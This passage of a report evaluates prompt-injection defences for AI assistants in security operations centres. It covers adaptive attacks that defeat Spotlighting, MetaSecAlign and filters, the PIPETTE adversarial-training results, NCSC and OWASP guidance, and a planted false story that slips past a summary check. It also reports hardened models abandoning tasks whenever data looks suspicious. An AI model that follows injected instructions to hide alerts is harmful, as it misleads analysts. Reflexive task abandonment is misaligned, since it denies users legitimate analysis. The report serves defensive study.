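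One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks part of the model's input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist example attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the adaptive attack 96%. The adaptive attack also succeeded 71% of the time against one of four separate filters and over 90% of the time against the other three. Pandey and Bhujang's structured prompt works similarly to Spotlighting, so it would probably do worse against adaptive attacks than it did in their tests.

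These rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in a SOC. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks a lot of computing power, and their attacks on filters used confidence scores that an outsider might not see. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences was a design like CaMeL, so the study is not evidence against separating reading from deciding.

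Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated tools that generate attacks for such training. Each tool attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained copies of the model on the successful attacks and tested them against three new kinds of attack. The table shows the result for the strongest.

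| Tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Success of new attacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, which used another model or training method. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. The gap between 19 and 11 could be partly due to chance, and the other gaps were only one or two tasks each. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always improve a defence, but it is weak evidence that they make it worse.

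He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encouraged variety but measured it by wording, so a reworded trick could count as new. A SOC choosing a product should therefore ask how many different techniques the vendor tested, because thousands of successful attacks may all use the same few.

Training can also make a model worse at its job. Llama-3.1-8B, a second small model, completed about 40% of ordinary tasks before this training and between 15% and 30% after it, depending on the attacks and training method. He and colleagues suggest that models may learn to abandon a task whenever the data looks suspicious. That would be a serious problem in a SOC, where much of the data is suspicious, because an attacker could more easily cause a denial of analysis.

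Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to continue with the user's task. Zorz reports that after this training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers who could revise their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training, so resistance doesn't always make a model less useful.

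Large commercial models have also become harder to attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who proposed the dual-model design in 2023, discusses an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that resisted 6,000 attempts. The true success rate would very likely be below 0.05% if those attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, but attackers don't choose at random, and one new idea might work repeatedly. Willison still advises against using such a system where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. The earlier tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 support his caution, since the model resisted Shah's planted commands but usually followed Tenet's.

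A SOC can run a modest adaptive test of its own by explaining the defences to a few skilled testers, giving them several days to revise their attacks, and counting how many malicious alerts the assistant hides or plays down. The test should include harmless alerts to measure false alarms, and the SOC should repeat it when the model or its instructions change. If the testers fail, the team has learned only that these people didn't find a weakness in the time they had.

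### What official guidance recommends

In the NCSC article, David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a continuing risk. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its powers for someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable.

His main advice is to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do. He considers blocking known phrases a poor defence, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. By that standard, a SOC can more easily justify using a model to explain alerts that analysts will see anyway than letting it close alerts by itself.

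David C worries that companies will repeat their experience with SQL injection, in which attackers insert commands into database requests. Developers built many websites before they dealt with that problem, and it took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) updated its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications on 4 August 2026. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects expert concern more than a count of real attacks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "excessive agency" third, which covers the kind of risk a SOC takes when it gives a response agent too much power.

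Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists guardrails, giving a model only the tools it needs, and checking its output among the measures OWASP recommends. Restricting tools limits the damage a response agent can do, but it does little for an assistant that only writes summaries. Checking the output is more relevant there, provided the check uses independent records. In the file server example, the false story about a migration would have passed a check of the summary's format. A program that searched the change register would have found a ticket for a printer instead.
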